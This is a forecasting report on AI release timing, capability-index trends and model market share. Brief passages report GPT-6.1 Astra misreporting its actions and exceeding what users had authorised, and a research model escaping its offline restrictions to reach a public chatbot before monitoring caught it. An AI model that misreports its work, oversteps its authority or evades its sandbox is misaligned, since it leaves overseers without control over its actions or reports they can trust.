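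Governments have since become more involved, which makes release dates harder to predict. Anthropic promised US officials earlier access to models that matter for national security. In August the White House briefed companies on a plan to evaluate models before release, but the companies still didn't know how long a review would take, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The European Union gained powers that month to inspect models and restrict their sale, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A model's release date could therefore differ between Europe and the United States.

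### OpenAI's delays and pauses

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, and it told the White House that the release would be late. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI nevertheless launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

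The trend line through earlier record-setters' scores predicted Astra's score to within half a point. It did not predict the delay or OpenAI's decision to keep the model's most advanced cyber abilities from the public. Outsiders can't tell how long the delay was because OpenAI had not published an original date. August's announcements could also mislead forecasters. Anyone who took them to mean that Astra was months away would have predicted its release date less accurately than someone who ignored them.

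OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because the model misreported its actions more often than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The next Astra on sale was GPT-6.2, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares directly with GPT-6 Astra.

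The loss would have made a forecast about OpenAI's flagship badly wrong, but it would hardly have affected a trend forecast. OpenAI's releases had been 35 days apart on average, which implied another in early October. By that month the company had released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, so its pace looked normal. Progress at the frontier also stayed on trend, since Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had matched GPT-6 Astra by 23 October.

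OpenAI's second pause had a separate cause. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to work offline got round its restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most powerful models until 1 October.

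Pauses in training mostly affect models that are still months from release, so ignoring them would have made a trend forecast for September only slightly less accurate. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If frontier models had not improved at all during that time, the frontier would have been about one ECI point lower, which is roughly how far a record-setting model usually falls from the trend line. The hold on OpenAI's largest training run could matter more, but the company hasn't disclosed enough to estimate its effect.

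### The gap between internal and released models

How far the released frontier trails developers' internal models depends on how long they hold each one back. If they keep each new model to themselves for h months, then

released frontier on date t = internal frontier on date (t − h)

As long as h, the lag between the internal and public frontiers, stays the same, both frontiers rise at the same rate and a trend line through released models works well. If the internal frontier rises 14 points a year and h grows from two months to five during the year, the public gets nine months of progress, or 10.5 points. If h instead shrinks from five months to two, the public gets 15 months of progress, or 17.5 points. Someone tracking only released models could therefore mistake a change in release policy for a change in the pace of research.

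Outsiders can rarely measure h. FutureSearch found some scores for OpenAI's unreleased models, including 0.875 on the design test BenchCAD 2.0, where Astra scored 0.594, but a few results chosen by the developer don't show how far ahead those models are overall. The gap also exists between versions of the same model. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all keep their most cyber-capable versions for vetted users. Ordinary customers can therefore buy only versions that are deliberately weaker.

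The gap may grow as models become more useful for AI research. In the interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only 20% expected companies to release them publicly. One researcher thought that companies would keep the largest model and sell cheaper ones trained on its output. Others pointed to pressures to release models, such as the need for revenue and a culture of boasting about capabilities.

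A model can also be in use long before it is released. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from models that do privileged work inside a company, whether or not those models are public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that this internal work helps determine which models the public gets later, and when. If so, companies already hold some of the most relevant evidence about next year's releases, but forecasters can't see it.

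### Whether announcements can be trusted

Critics of this approach say that outsiders can't observe intentions, and that companies announce what suits them. Willison thought Anthropic's caution about Mythos was justified, but noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create interest in it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed several of Astra's published scores after the launch. Anthropic and OpenAI also had investors to impress, since both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

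General statements about the pace of AI have been especially poor guides to release dates. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. In June it called for a global pause in AI development, Axios reported, and launched Fable 5 the same month. Altman and Amodei both called for slower development in September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Specific plans are more informative, but even a plan for the following month can fall through, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

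Forecasters who rely on intentions can reply that actions that require sacrifice are better evidence than words. OpenAI gave up weeks of training time in August, which would be a lot to give up for publicity. Anthropic moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable 5's launch and doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. That would have been a strong sign that a release was close, but Anthropic disclosed it only on 30 June, three weeks after the launch.

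## Whether steady trends or sudden jumps better predict new models

Forecasters who can't see a company's plans can study the scores of its released models, but they disagree about whether those scores follow a steady trend or move in jumps. Either kind of curve can fit scores the forecaster already has, so the fairest comparison is a held-out test, in which the forecaster fits each curve to earlier models' scores and checks how well it predicts later ones.

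### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough test of this kind is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fits eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML. In the table, t is time and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

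| Curve | Expected score | How progress behaves |
|---|---|---|
| One line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Two separate lines | a + bt, fitted once for reasoning models and once for the rest | One jump and one change of pace |
| Bent line | One line, with a single bend if the data support it | At most one change of pace |
| Line with a log term | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
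| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Speeds up at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on date t₀ |

For the ECI, the first round of the test used only models released by June 2024. The researchers fitted the curves to those models, measured the curves' errors on later models, then added the next model to the data and repeated. They decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on the six months after each cut-off.

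On three of the four measures, the two separate lines had the smallest errors. The line for reasoning models starts higher and rises two to three times as fast, so the best description of the record has both a jump in level and a steeper slope. The result held when the researchers counted only the main numbered releases, and when they filled in the days between releases so that frequent launches wouldn't look like faster progress.

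WeirdML was the only measure that showed no sign of a speed-up, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a speed-up could easily have gone undetected. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well, so progress may have sped up less in other kinds of work.

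Several of the curves that speed up did nearly as well as the two lines. Epoch AI kept a curve in contention if it beat the winner in at least 5% of trials that each left out a small part of the data, and more than one curve passed on each measure. These curves have almost the same shape over a short period. Suppose one rises at a constant 14 points a year, and another starts at 12 points a year and speeds up by 2.4 points a year each year. During the first 20 months they are never more than 0.8 points apart, which is less than the usual scatter of models around the trend. The gap is 1.3 points six months later and 4.8 points three years from the start. A six-month test can show that progress has sped up without showing which curve to use for a long forecast.

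The two-line fit also relied on hindsight. The test fitted each curve without the later scores, but the researchers already knew that reasoning models would form a separate class. In June 2024 there were no reasoning models, so nobody could have fitted the second line.

The jump in level was visible almost at once after the break, but measuring the new slope took several more models. By the end of 2024, two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, had set ECI records. A line through their scores rises 23 points a year and gives 154 for mid-June 2025, while the older trend gives 137.5. The best score by then was 147.5. The closest simple forecast would have been 146, from starting at o1's score and adding progress at the old rate.

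### Why published slopes differ

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The September 2026 version puts these rates at 6 and 14. The estimates differ mostly because of choices about the data and the shape of the fitted line.

The earlier analysis starts in December 2021, 15 months before GPT-4's release, and the best score rose by about 22 points over those months. The newer one starts with GPT-4, so it leaves out that steep rise and begins with a year in which the frontier hardly moved. Its slower line also stops following the frontier after September 2024 and instead tracks non-reasoning models such as GPT-4.5, which came out two months after o1 but scored five points lower.

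The earlier analysis also required its two segments to meet. In the newer one, the lines are separate and are 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini came out. A joined line can't jump, so it has to fit that gap by bending earlier and rising more steeply. That may be why its bend comes before the first reasoning models. The date of the bend is uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024.

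The two analyses conflict less than their headline numbers suggest. The earlier one's 90% intervals, 6 to 11 points a year before the bend and 13 to 18 after it, include the newer analysis's estimates. One-year forecasts based on the two analyses' slopes after the bend would differ by only about 1.5 points.

### How far Mythos Preview jumped

Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the strongest candidate for a second jump. Anthropic scored it on an internal version of the ECI. A line through the scores of the company's earlier leading models, up to Opus 4.6, rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was 1.0 points above the line, which is within the normal scatter.

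Anthropic also fitted a bent line and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. Forecasting AI Futures reports that this ratio depended heavily on where the company put the bend.

| Bend placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The two later slopes represent almost the same total gain. A slope of 28.8 points a year amounts to 10.6 points over the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and a slope of 67.4 points a year amounts to 11.3 points over the 61 days from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The second slope is more than twice as steep because it covers a similar gain in less than half the time. If Anthropic had announced an identical model three weeks later, the steeper slope would have been about 50 points a year and the gentler one about 25. Neither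 fit included any later models, so neither shows whether the climb continued.

Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence against a new slope than its score suggests. Mowshowitz argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview was above trend because it was larger, and that Opus 4.7's place on the trend line supports this. But a smaller model returning to the line doesn't show what the next *large* model will do. Opus 4.7 also came out only nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, far too soon for Mythos Preview to have helped much with building it, although Anthropic's staff probably had Mythos Preview for some time before the announcement. Opus 4.8 came out seven weeks after Mythos Preview, and Anthropic (2026) concluded that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

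The size of the jump can't be carried over to the public index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the measure, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with sparse links to Epoch's public data. Opus 4.6 scores roughly 153 on Anthropic's graph and 155.0 on Epoch's. Anthropic may also have worked harder on the abilities its own benchmarks test. The day after publishing its report on the model, Anthropic (2026) renamed the measure to distinguish it from the public leaderboard.

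Public scores show a jump within Anthropic's models. Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 on 28 May, and Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, scored 162.5 12 days later. That gain equals about four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had already reached 161.7 in April, so much of Anthropic's jump was catching up with OpenAI, and Fable 5 raised the frontier by just 0.8 points. Forecasters needed to allow for the jump when predicting Anthropic's next model, but could have ignored it when predicting the best public score.

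### Later models compared with the earlier line

Scores since April 2026 allow a further test. A line fitted to the 11 reasoning models that had set ECI records by then rises 13.4 points a year. The table compares its forecasts with those from a single line fitted to all 16 record-setters since GPT-4, with no allowance for the break in 2024.

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Reasoning models only | All since GPT-4 |
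|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 159.4 | 158.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 161.1 | 160.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 164 | 164.2 | 163.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 166 | 164.3 | 163.3 |

The reasoning-model line was off by 1.4 points on average, or between five and six weeks of progress, and the single line was off by 2.2 points. Recognising the 2024 break therefore helped, but a forecaster who ignored it would still have done tolerably well. Adding Mythos Preview's 5.8 points to the reasoning-model line would have been a much worse mistake, raising its average error to 4.5 points.

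The test is slightly easier than a real forecast because it uses the scores that Epoch AI published in September for models released before April. Later results had influenced some of those scores. Three of the four new models scored above the reasoning-model line. This is weak evidence that progress was a little faster than before, because even the largest miss, for GPT-5.5 Pro, is within the 90% interval for that model's score.

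Claude Fable 5.2 is a more serious challenge to the trend. Globaia's November figure for it, 174, is about seven points above the reasoning-model line. Two or three of those points probably come from changes to the index, since Epoch had raised the scores of Fable 5.1 and Astra by that much in October. The remaining four or five points would still be about twice the line's largest error in the table. The steady trend was the better guide from April to September, but November's result may be the start of a departure from it.

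### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

Data on unreleased models can also help test whether the trend's slope has changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal scores, computing data and about 15 staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. Overall, it judged that the speed-up was about twofold on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves.

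The best available evidence that the slope inside Anthropic has changed comes from the internal models that followed Mythos Preview. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express. If Mythos Preview had been an outlier, adding later models should have pulled the estimated speed-up back towards 1. Instead, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out, it rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic report to 1.9.

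In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different groups of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. On that reading, Anthropic's underlying pace would be about 24 points a year instead of 29. The analysis was informal, but it identifies a real problem with the estimate of 1.9. A bent line can't show a jump separately, so it turns any jump into extra slope, as Epoch's joined line did for 2024.

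The cause of a speed-up also matters, because one that comes from AI assistance is more likely to last than one that comes from a single discovery. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to human research. Its staff then reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that AI was making its overall progress less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace would require roughly ten times the reported productivity gain. By October, staff using the best internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold, and METR thought AI was causing most of the current speed-up. Either Anthropic's earlier calculation underestimated AI's effect, or the speed-up has other large causes. METR believes other causes did matter in late 2025.

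METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public report had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were unsure what it meant. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers.

Epoch's public scores provide a rough independent check. The score of Anthropic's best released model rose by 12.9 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It then rose by 18.5 points a year, 1.4 times as fast, from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5.1 in September 2026. Each rate depends on only two models, but the ratio supports a moderate speed-up in Anthropic's released models and is nearer the bottom of METR's range than the middle.

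### Whether the scale could create a jump

Sceptics can object that all these comparisons treat an ECI point as a fixed amount of ability, like a degree on a thermometer. In one narrow sense it is. The index's equation can be rewritten as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

where p is the expected score on a benchmark. One more point of capability, C, always adds the same amount, α, to the log-odds of success on that benchmark. But the gain from 155 to 160 may take far less research than the gain from 130 to 135, or be worth far less to users. If the scale is stretched at some point, steady improvement will look like a jump when models pass through it.

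Small differences in score change a model's estimated capability most near the top of a benchmark. On ARC-AGI, raising the score from 50% to 55% corresponds to about one ECI point, while raising it from 90% to 95% corresponds to 3.6. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index were below Mythos Preview's level, so small differences in its results could have changed its estimated capability substantially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure in public models.

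METR's time horizon is measured in a more familiar unit, minutes, but the size of a speed-up still depends on the scale. In the data used by Epoch AI, the horizon rose from 5 to 19 minutes in the 15 months between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 39 to 137 minutes in the less than eight months between o1 and GPT-5. Both increases are about 1.8 doublings, so the later progress was twice as fast in doublings per month, but about 15 times as fast in minutes per month.

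Ramez Naam takes the objection further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Naam points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If Naam is right, a sharp rise in the index might bring only a modest improvement on real tasks. A forecast of that rise could still be correct, so the objection affects what capability forecasts imply about real work more than how accurate they are.

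Stretching the scale changes the distances between models but never their order, so it can't explain why Mythos Preview remained ahead of two Opus models that Anthropic released after it. The 2024 break is also fairly certain to be real, because Epoch found it on three measures with different scales. The size of each jump is much less certain than the fact that it happened.

### Telling an outlier from a new slope

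One high score could be an outlier, a lasting jump or the start of a faster pace. Telling which requires scores from later frontier models, since a smaller or cheaper model may fall back to the old trend line for reasons unrelated to the pace of research. Epoch would also have to score the later models on the same version of the index as the surprising model.

Frontier models released around May 2027 will provide the useful evidence about Fable 5.2's jump. If Fable 5.2 was an outlier, new record-setters should score about 176, where the old trend will be by then after adjusting for recent changes to the index. If the jump was lasting but the pace of improvement is unchanged, they should score about 181. If public frontier models are now improving at the pace METR found inside Anthropic, they should score about 188. Scores can easily be off by three points, so one model near 188 would be strong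 evidence of a faster pace, but distinguishing an outlier from a lasting jump would probably take several models.

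## Whether a more capable model wins its rivals' users

A correct forecast of a model's score helps predict its share only if people switch to more capable models. Nobody can observe all use of AI, so researchers test this with partial measures that each cover different users.

| Measure of share | Whose use it mainly covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent through a marketplace | Software developers | Differences in price |
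| Spending | Paying customers | Free use |
| Downloads or installed copies | People who run open-weight models | Closed models, and whether anyone uses the copy |
| Use in scientific papers | Researchers | Recent use, since papers take months to appear |
| Subscribers | Consumers and office workers | How much each person uses the model |

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and developers usually charge other companies by the token when their software uses a model. The best public record of token use comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives programmers access to hundreds of models through one connection. Changing models there takes little effort, so its users should be more likely than most to switch to a more capable one.

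### Early evidence from OpenRouter

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and looked closely at three releases. Use of each new model jumped immediately and levelled off within a few weeks, although some slower growth followed.

The releases differed in where that use came from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took users from Claude 3.5 Sonnet but had no visible effect on DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap and fast model, was soon used more than any of the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of them lost use when it arrived. Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly without an obvious drop in the use of other models. Fradkin thinks the Gemini models enlarged the market. OpenRouter's total use rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion over those months, so a model whose use stayed flat would have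 lost four-fifths of its share.

The most capable model wasn't always the most used. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.4% without extended reasoning, and it cost less than half as much per input token, but people still used Claude more. This comparison is early and unfair to Gemini, because the data end less than three weeks after its launch and Google at first limited how many requests people could make.

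Fradkin also found that popular apps used several models at once. Two coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, Gemini 2.5 Pro second, and several others less. This could mean that individual users mix models, or only that different users of the same app prefer different models.

A larger follow-up, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that most companies have one main model. It added records from companies that buy models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The fraction of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies still gave over 90% of their use to a single model. The researchers think the use of other models was mostly experimentation. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) reports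 that the average account on OpenRouter has used more than five models. The data cover more than two years, so accounts probably used many of those models one after another.

### What changed by 2026

New models continued to gain use quickly. The ten most used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its tokens, up from about 30% in September. None of them existed in February. Demirer and colleagues also found that new Sonnet models still took usage mainly from older Sonnets. The leading developer changed during the year from Anthropic to Google and then to xAI, whose Grok Code Fast 1 replaced Claude as the model programmers used most. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, reports that two DeepSeek models had over half of open-model use in late 2024, but a year later no open model had more than a quarter.

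Most of this use went to models well below the frontier. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the Artificial Analysis index (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), but about nine-tenths of tokens went to models scoring 0.6 or less. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. A better frontier model may therefore win programmers but hardly affect translation, where cheaper models were already good enough.

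The largest change came in 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimated how much of the usage on OpenRouter went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from the four US developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
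| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

These developers held first place on the ECI throughout, so a forecast that tied share to the capability lead would have failed badly. The replacement formula that epidemiologists use for variants would have failed badly too. Fitted to the first two rows, it gives the four developers about 60% in July 2026, more than twice their actual share. Their share fell even though their use nearly tripled in six months, because everyone else's use grew almost sixteenfold.

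Part of the shift reflects a change in how tokens are used. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that by summer 2026 most OpenRouter tokens came from agents, which call other software as they work through a task. Agents often send the same text again at each step, and Borri and colleagues found that this repeated text had grown to between two-fifths and half of all tokens by April. If a few companies moved heavy agent work to cheap models, token shares could change a great deal without many customers switching. The last week in the table also began only four days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so it may not be typical.

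Ranking developers by spending would give a different order. Taboga cites average prices from mid-2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If the four developers' customers paid the closed-model price and everyone else paid the open-model price, the four developers' 23% of tokens would account for 71% of spending. Prices have changed since then, and some of the other models are also closed, so the true figure could be quite different. The example shows that a forecast of "market share" can be right when share is measured in dollars but wrong when it is measured in tokens.

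OpenRouter also handles only about 2% of the world's tokens, by Borri and colleagues' estimate, and its data exclude conversations in ChatGPT's own app. Its 2026 figures are good evidence that cheap models can take share from more capable ones among programmers, but weak evidence about subscribers.

### How long scientists keep using a model

Scientific papers provide a longer record. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models released up to 2023 through the papers that cited them up to 2025. Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each citation, based on the surrounding sentences, by whether the researchers had only mentioned the model, used it as it was, or trained it further. Only the last two counted as adoption, and using a model for help with writing didn't count. Of 108,514 citing papers, 22,504 had adopted a model.

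The classifier wrongly labelled 6% of background sentences as adoption in a hand-checked sample, and it found only 58% of the real cases. Missed cases make a model look less popular, but they don't change when its use peaked as long as the classifier misses the same fraction every year. Trišović scaled each model's yearly count to its own maximum and fitted a curve:

use at age t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂t²

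When β₂ is negative, the curve rises and then falls, peaking at −β₁ / (2β₂). For models released in 2023, β₁ was 1.38 and β₂ was −0.45, which puts the peak at 1.5 years. Models from 2019 peaked after 4.0 years and those from 2022 after 2.0. Across individual models, each later release year was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. Trišović defined lifespan as the time a model's use stays above half its maximum.

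The first figure is probably too high, because the analysis leaves out models whose use is still rising. It includes a 2019 model that took four years to peak but excludes a 2023 model that will take just as long, because that model had not peaked by 2025. The 2023 models that remain are the ones that peaked early. Trišović excluded only three models for this reason, so the bias is limited. The short records are a bigger concern, because a 2023 model has only three yearly counts. A quadratic curve can pass exactly through any three points, so one weak year is enough to create a peak.

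Trišović repeated the analysis using only models with at least four years of data, and the yearly reduction in time to peak fell from 27% to 18%. The shortening is therefore probably real, but its speed is uncertain. At 27% a year, the time to peak halves every 2.2 years, and at 18% it halves every 3.5 years. The lower figure comes from older models, so it would not reflect any recent acceleration.

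Release year predicted a model's lifespan much better than its size, its design or whether its weights were open. Larger models attracted more adopters in total, but they didn't clearly stay in use longer than others from the same year. Trišović thinks newer rivals displaced the older models, although the data can't prove it. If so, how long a model keeps its users depends more on how soon good alternatives appear than on how capable the model was at launch.

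### Old and tiny models on private servers

People who run models on their own machines don't have to replace them. Many use Ollama, a program that downloads and runs open-weight models. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for publicly reachable Ollama servers. They found servers at 152,137 addresses and recorded which models each server had installed.

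In July 2025, smollm2:135m became the most widely installed model, and it stayed in first place. It has 135 million parameters, about one 20,000th as many as Kimi K3, and made up 8% of all the installed models that the researchers recorded. The scan also found Llama 3 and Mistral models on nearly every day of the study. It counted installed copies but couldn't detect how often anyone used them, and servers left open to the internet are probably not typical.

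The server software was just as slow to change. The most common version of Ollama over the year was 0.1.33, from 2024. For the five security flaws that Xu and colleagues tracked, between 0.4% and 2.9% of the affected servers had upgraded by the end. Shares can still change quickly when hardly anybody switches. For one flaw, the fraction of servers with an unsafe version fell from 55% to 24% in seven months because old servers disappeared and new ones started with newer software.

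Old models also stay in use on commercial services. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that customers of hosted open models still used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models had come out, probably in part because they had already built it into their software. This single snapshot doesn't show how fast those customers were leaving.

### A simulated market with late arrivals

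Real markets don't show what would have happened if a model had come out earlier. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) studied this by simulating a market with seven real models and ten simulated users. At each step, five users asked a model of their choice a factual question. Users became more likely to choose a model again after a correct answer and less likely after a wrong one. Six models competed for 100 steps, and then the seventh joined for another 100.

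Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven models, arrived late in one simulation, and DeepSeek V3.2, which was about average, arrived late in the other. All seven models were present in the second half of both simulations, so the results for that half show the effect of arriving late.

| Model | Share in proportion to accuracy | Share if present from the start | Share if it arrived late |
|---|---|---|---|
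| Qwen3 | 29% | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 12% | 12% |

Entering late reduced Qwen3's share by more than a third but did not reduce DeepSeek's. When Qwen3 entered late, DeepSeek fell from 21% to 12% and Grok 4.1 from 14% to 4%, while Kimi K2.5, the second most accurate model, stayed at 29%. Qwen3's gains came mainly from weaker models.

DeepSeek got almost exactly the share that its accuracy implied, which doesn't fit well with Kim and colleagues' argument that it struggled because Qwen3 already dominated the market it entered. The simulation is also tiny, and chance clearly mattered. Before Qwen3 arrived, DeepSeek had 21% and Llama 3.3 had 14%, although their accuracy scores were practically equal. The simulated users faced no prices or delays and cared only about correct answers, but their choices still didn't match the ranking by accuracy.

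### What slows a switch

Real customers also consider a model's speed and availability. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier when it came out, and running the Artificial Analysis tests on it cost $2,437, compared with $5,631 for Claude Fable 5. But it produced text less than half as fast as Claude Fable 5. Taboga reports that within days Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted the model. A forecast based on Kimi K3's score and price would also have had to account for how many customers Moonshot could accept.

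Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, yet buyers respond only weakly to the difference. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a host cuts its price by 10%, its use rises by only slightly more than 10%. If buyers cared about price alone, nearly all of them would move to the cheapest host. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, which probably explains part of the weak response.

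Habit seems to keep users on a few models much more than on others. The investor Tunguz (2025) interprets OpenRouter's figures as showing that most models lose 60–70% of their users within a month. Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 40–50%, while GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1 kept 25–35%. Many early users are only trying a model out, so a forecast of its share based on the first two weeks after launch could be far too high.

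Large organisations switch models more slowly for other reasons. Banks, hospitals and public bodies need guarantees about how a supplier handles their data, and a company they can hold liable if something goes wrong. Their staff may also have connected a coding tool to many internal systems. Taboga argues that these obstacles protect established developers, but that large enough savings can overcome them. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

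Companies also have to check that their prompts, the written instructions they give a model, still work when they switch models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when Tursio, which sells a search tool for business databases, ran its existing tests on two newer OpenAI models. Its old prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so it left out steps that the older model had inferred. After Tursio rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. A more capable model can thus perform worse for a customer until the customer rewrites its prompts.

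Customers who need original answers have a good reason not to choose the most popular model. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studied this with Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if nobody else gives it. Two players who use the same model tend to give the same answers, so one of them may do better with a weaker model that gives different ones. In the experiments, the best model depended on how many players were competing, and the results suggest that weaker models would keep some market share. The same may be true in advertising or art, where originality matters, but it would hardly apply to translation or bookkeeping.

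### What forces a switch

These obstacles stop mattering when a developer switches an old model off, because its users have to move whether or not they prefer the replacement. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would retire GPT-4-32k a year later. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave only three months' notice that it would retire that model too, and the company had to move again, to GPT-4.1.

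A retirement date is unusually solid information for a forecaster because the old model's share of its developer's service will be zero after it. The date doesn't determine where the customers go, but the successor in the same lineage is a reasonable first guess. Tursio stayed with OpenAI both times, and Sonnet users on OpenRouter mostly moved to newer Sonnets. Open-weight models have no such date for people who run their own copies, which helps explain why old ones remain on Ollama servers.

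### What a share forecast needs besides capability

A simple way to combine these effects is to separate use that stays where it is from use that is open to competition. Let k be the fraction of next month's total use that carries over with its present model, and let c be the fraction of the remaining use that a particular model wins. Then

share next month = k × share this month + (1 − k) × c

Suppose a new model wins 40% of the use that is open to competition. If 90% of use carries over each month, the model will have a 19% share after six months. If only 50% carries over, it will have 39%, about twice as much, even though its appeal is the same.

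Habit, contracts and tested prompts raise k, while model retirements lower it. Market growth also lowers k, because new use has no existing model to stay with. On OpenRouter, weekly token use in January 2026 was only 13% of July's, so k could have averaged at most 71% a month, even if all of January's use had stayed with the same models.

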